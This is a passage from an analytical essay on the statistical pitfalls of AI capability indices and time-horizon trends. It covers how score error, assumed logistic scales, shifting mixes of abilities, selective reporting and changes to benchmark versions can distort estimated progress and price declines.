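Noise could still exaggerate the open-source discount. If open models are less capable on average, an open model will tend to have lower true ability than a closed model with the same noisy score. If the scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the two groups differ by one standard deviation on average, matching on scores would leave a true gap of 0.1 standard deviations. At a price gradient of 1.0, that gap would account for a price difference of about 10%, far too little to explain a discount of 90%.

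How a study weights its prices can matter more than how it treats score error. The hedonic index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* falls by 71% a year, faster than any of Zhu's main estimates. It gives more weight to models that sell more tokens, covers a longer period and controls for other features such as speed. Zhu could test weighting only on the 56 models with usage data for 2025, with a single regression for the whole year. Weighting by tokens raised the annual fall in log prices from 1.94 to 3.07. That increase is about three times the difference between plausible values and plug-in scores in the main index.

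## Which errors do the reported intervals leave out?

The interval around a capability score covers only the errors the measurement model describes. The Bayesian ECI allows for noise in benchmark results and for uncertainty in each benchmark's difficulty and slope. But it assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, that one ability drives all the results, and that whatever remains is independent noise. If any of these assumptions is wrong, joint draws and one-stage estimation carry the error into the second-stage slope without widening its interval, and more data would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

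### The assumed curve sets the distances

Benchmark results can rank models, but the distances between them depend on the assumed curve. In the table, a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and the best model's ability θ rises by 0.5 a year. The last two columns show the same models on two other scales.

| Year | Expected result | θ | exp(θ) | ln(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.00 |
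| 1 | 38% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 62% | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 73% | 3.0 | 20.1 | 1.10 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, accelerates on the second and slows down on the third. The benchmark results cannot show which scale is right. With x = exp(θ) and D = exp(d), for example, the logistic curve becomes

expected result = xᵃ / (xᵃ + Dᵃ)

This predicts the same percentage as before for every model on every benchmark.

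Educational researchers met this problem when studying how gaps between groups of children change. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value Added*, accepts that item response theory can produce an interval scale, on which equal distances mean equal differences in ability, but notes that the necessary conditions are hard to verify. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled reading scores from two US surveys without changing the children's ranking. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap between black and white children in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

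The same problem affects regressions that test whether one variable changes the effect of another. Domingue (2022) shows that linear models can produce spurious interactions when the outcome lacks an interval scale. A finding that extra compute raises capability more for reasoning models than for other models could be an artefact of this kind.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no natural interval scale. On the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, purely because of the curve's shape. Lewis considers the choice between common curves fairly minor, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. The bigger problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results determine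 only the order of the models. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions might not be linear in the abilities people care about.

The correlation of 0.97 is better support for ranking models by their scores than for estimating a slope from those scores. Zhu's two versions of one scale ranked models almost identically but led to very different estimates of the price decline.

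Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, considers benchmark scores useful for rough rankings, tracking milestones and measuring lags. If open models reach GPT-5's level eight months after GPT-5's release, the lag is eight months on any scale that keeps the models in order. An analyst can also measure how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same level as an earlier one.

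*Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* (Nielsen 2015), a preliminary study of US test scores, found that changes in a gap are more sensitive to errors in the test scale than the gap itself. The true and observed scales would have to differ by at least two standard deviations at some point to reverse the sign of the gap in reading scores between black and white students in one survey. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations could be enough to reverse the sign of the change over time in the reading gap between richer and poorer students. By analogy, the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 is much safer than the claim that progress sped up between them.

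Bond and Lang later suggested tying test scores to adult outcomes, which solves the problem for anyone who accepts the outcome as the right measure. METR's time horizons similarly measure AI ability in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaced the usual straight-line relationship between log human time and task difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

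Researchers who use an outside measure still have to choose its units. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. That increase is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in minutes, and is 1.3 doublings on a log scale.

The most direct way to check the assumed curve is to repeat the whole analysis with the straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues compared only the fit of the two. The line had an R² of 0.868 and the logistic curve 0.864, but the logistic curve did better on the Akaike criterion. They did not recompute the trend with the line.

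The trend could differ between the two curves because they convert the same benchmark gains into different capability gains. A rise from 90% to 95% counts 1.8 times as much as a rise from 50% to 60% on the logistic curve, but only half as much on the straight line. An acceleration that appears with both curves is more credible, although both analyses still assume that all benchmarks share one shape.

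*Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017) offers another robustness check. It normalises test scores in a way that gives the same result under any order-preserving rescaling. Simply replacing scores with ranks would not work for an AI trend because, as Lewis notes, a developer who split one large improvement into 100 small releases would seem to have made much faster progress.

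### Several abilities in one number

A score that combines several abilities can accelerate even when each ability improves at a constant rate. Suppose that models' knowledge improves by 4 points a year and their reasoning by 12. If early benchmarks give knowledge a weight of 75% and reasoning 25%, the combined score rises by 6 points a year. If later benchmarks reverse those weights, it rises by 10. A trend line would show progress speeding up by a factor of about 1.7, and the intervals around the scores would not reflect the change in weights.

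*Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, by Liao, Bolt and Kim, shows that when the easy and hard questions in a single test measure different abilities, the scale gives more weight to one ability at the bottom and to the other at the top. In a US reading test for young children, for example, the easiest questions ask for the names of letters, while the hardest involve decoding words or filling in blanks. The answers reflect two abilities with a correlation of 0.62. When the weighting shifts like this, the usual logistic model fits the answers poorly in systematic ways, and more flexible or asymmetric curves can fit better.

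Lewis suspects that something similar contributed to the ECI's acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, appeared around the time developers began to release reasoning models. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's test suite also combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the ECI and the time horizons could share an artefact, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

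Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate AI models better, in which case their steeper slopes in the measurement model would be correct. The older benchmarks' slopes may also look shallow because most tested models score close to the maximum on them.

The weight of each ability in the ECI depends partly on how many benchmarks happen to test it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which the second principal component separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to others, and in a regression comparing developers, this would appear as a difference in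 general capability.

One remedy is to estimate several abilities separately, but more than one solution can fit sparse data, as with the Policy Lab's four-axis index, which has two. According to the technical blog of ADELE, a project that defines the abilities in advance, factor analyses of AI use benchmark sets with too little coverage and diversity. A more complex model of the same results cannot recover an ability that no benchmark measures.

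To check how much the mix of subjects matters, an analyst can refit the scores without any coding benchmarks, then without any mathematics benchmarks, and compare the second-stage slopes. Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random, which is a weaker test because a random subset tends to have the same mix as the full set. Random removal is still a useful baseline, because removing any group of benchmarks makes the scores noisier and can change the slope. A change in slope after removing a subject is evidence that the mix matters only if it is larger than the change from removing the same number of benchmarks at random.

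### Errors related to the outcome

The standard corrections assume that score error is unrelated to everything else in the regression. This is doubtful when developers can influence the scores. They choose which results to publish, may train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and announce results alongside new models. The errors may then depend on the developer, the release date and the model's commercial importance, which are also related to outcomes such as price and sales.

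In the running example, a regression of log price on capability has a true slope of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Suppose developers present their expensive models more favourably, so that the score error has a covariance of 0.10 with the part of log price that ability does not explain. The estimated slope is then (1 + 0.10) / 1.25 = 0.88, which is 12% too low. Dividing by the reliability of 0.8 to correct for noise raises it to 1.10, which is 10% too high.

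Croon's correction, regression calibration and ideal SIMEX would all give 1.10, because they remove the attenuation but not the covariance between the error and the price. Using a second capability index as an instrument would not solve the problem either if that index relied on the same published results.

Selective reporting can also distort a trend. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten equally informative benchmarks and publishes only the five best results. If the errors are independent and normal, the published results will be 0.74 standard deviations too high on average. If a single result leaves an uncertainty of 1.9 ECI points, as in the earlier ARC-AGI example, the model's score will be about 1.4 points too high. If developers gradually adopted this practice over two years, it would add about 0.7 points a year to the trend.

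Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they compile the data. Where a model had results under several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. If those results differed only by independent noise, the best of two would be 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of five would be 1.16 too high. Frontier models are tested more, so this bias could raise their scores the most.

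Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers optimise for benchmarks or report results selectively. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, they compared capability scores based on nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight major developers had published a result with scores based on ten for which none had. Scores from the first group were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, as random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap at least as large (average p-value 0.22).

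This result does not rule out a bias that matters for trends. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and an average difference does not show whether the gap was growing. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.12 units over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the 0.55 units of progress per year.

An analyst can refit the scores using only results from independent testers with a consistent set-up, which removes selective reporting by developers but not training towards the benchmarks. Restricting the benchmarks by age helps with other problems:

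- Benchmarks older than the model being scored cannot have been designed around its strengths, but the developer has had more time to train towards them.
- Benchmarks published after the model's release cannot have leaked into its training data, but their designers may have chosen questions with current models in mind.

A slope is more credible if it stays similar under both restrictions than under only one. Zhu's exclusion of suspect anchors is a related check. But with only about seven results per model, each restriction leaves many models with too few results to score precisely.

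### Changing tests and few sources

A benchmark can keep its name while the test changes. Its designers may correct questions or release a new version, and evaluators may change the prompts, the tools or the amount of computation a model can use. Jo and Wilson describe a benchmark result as

result = true level + effects of phrasing, settings and context + noise

Repeating the same test averages out only the noise. The effect of phrasing might average to zero across all the natural ways to ask a question, but a benchmark usually includes only one phrasing. The effect of settings can also depend on a model's release date. If evaluators give newer models better tools, some of the estimated progress will come from the tools.

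Costa (2026) set out to forecast capability milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits the data instead. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and includes 62 selected AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, from 27 sources.

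| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the audit | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With a training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A regression of time horizon on training compute could therefore use only seven systems, all closed. It would also leave out the most recent models, because no closed system released in 2026 has a compute estimate. Whether data are missing depends on the developer and release date, so the slope for these seven systems may not apply to the others.

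Costa also tested whether new versions of a test keep the same scale, using seven systems with time horizons from both versions of METR's test suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio holds more widely, a forecaster who joined the two series without converting them would find progress 21% faster after the changeover, even if the actual rate had not changed. Costa's regression treats the old time horizons as exact, so independent noise in them would make the estimated ratio too low.

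Whether a new test appears to preserve the distances between models can also depend on the assumed curve. Six systems had results on both MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa found a slope of 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using logarithms, where a slope of 1 would mean the distances were preserved. With so few systems, the two comparisons could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

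The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, and a standard measure of concentration gives the equivalent of about 1.85 equally large sources. These figures describe Costa's sample, which partly reflects the planned analysis of compute and capability. The ECI uses a much wider range of tests.

Even a wide range of tests may provide less independent evidence than it seems to. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend could amount to about three data points. That would happen if the errors in their trends had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the average trend would then be 2.6 times the value calculated by assuming independent errors.

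To check for these problems, an analyst can leave out one source at a time and use systems tested on both versions of a benchmark to convert the old results to the new scale. Forecasters can also test their methods on old data. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case because it was just before the first reasoning models. When they included data from before 2023, the forecast underestimated progress by more.

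A stricter test would refit the capability scores using only the benchmark results available on a chosen date, then forecast later results on individual benchmarks. Forecasting benchmark results rather than capability scores avoids having to match old scores to a newer scale. If the 90% intervals contained only 60% of the later results across many such tests, the intervals would be too narrow, but the tests would not show which of the omitted errors was responsible.
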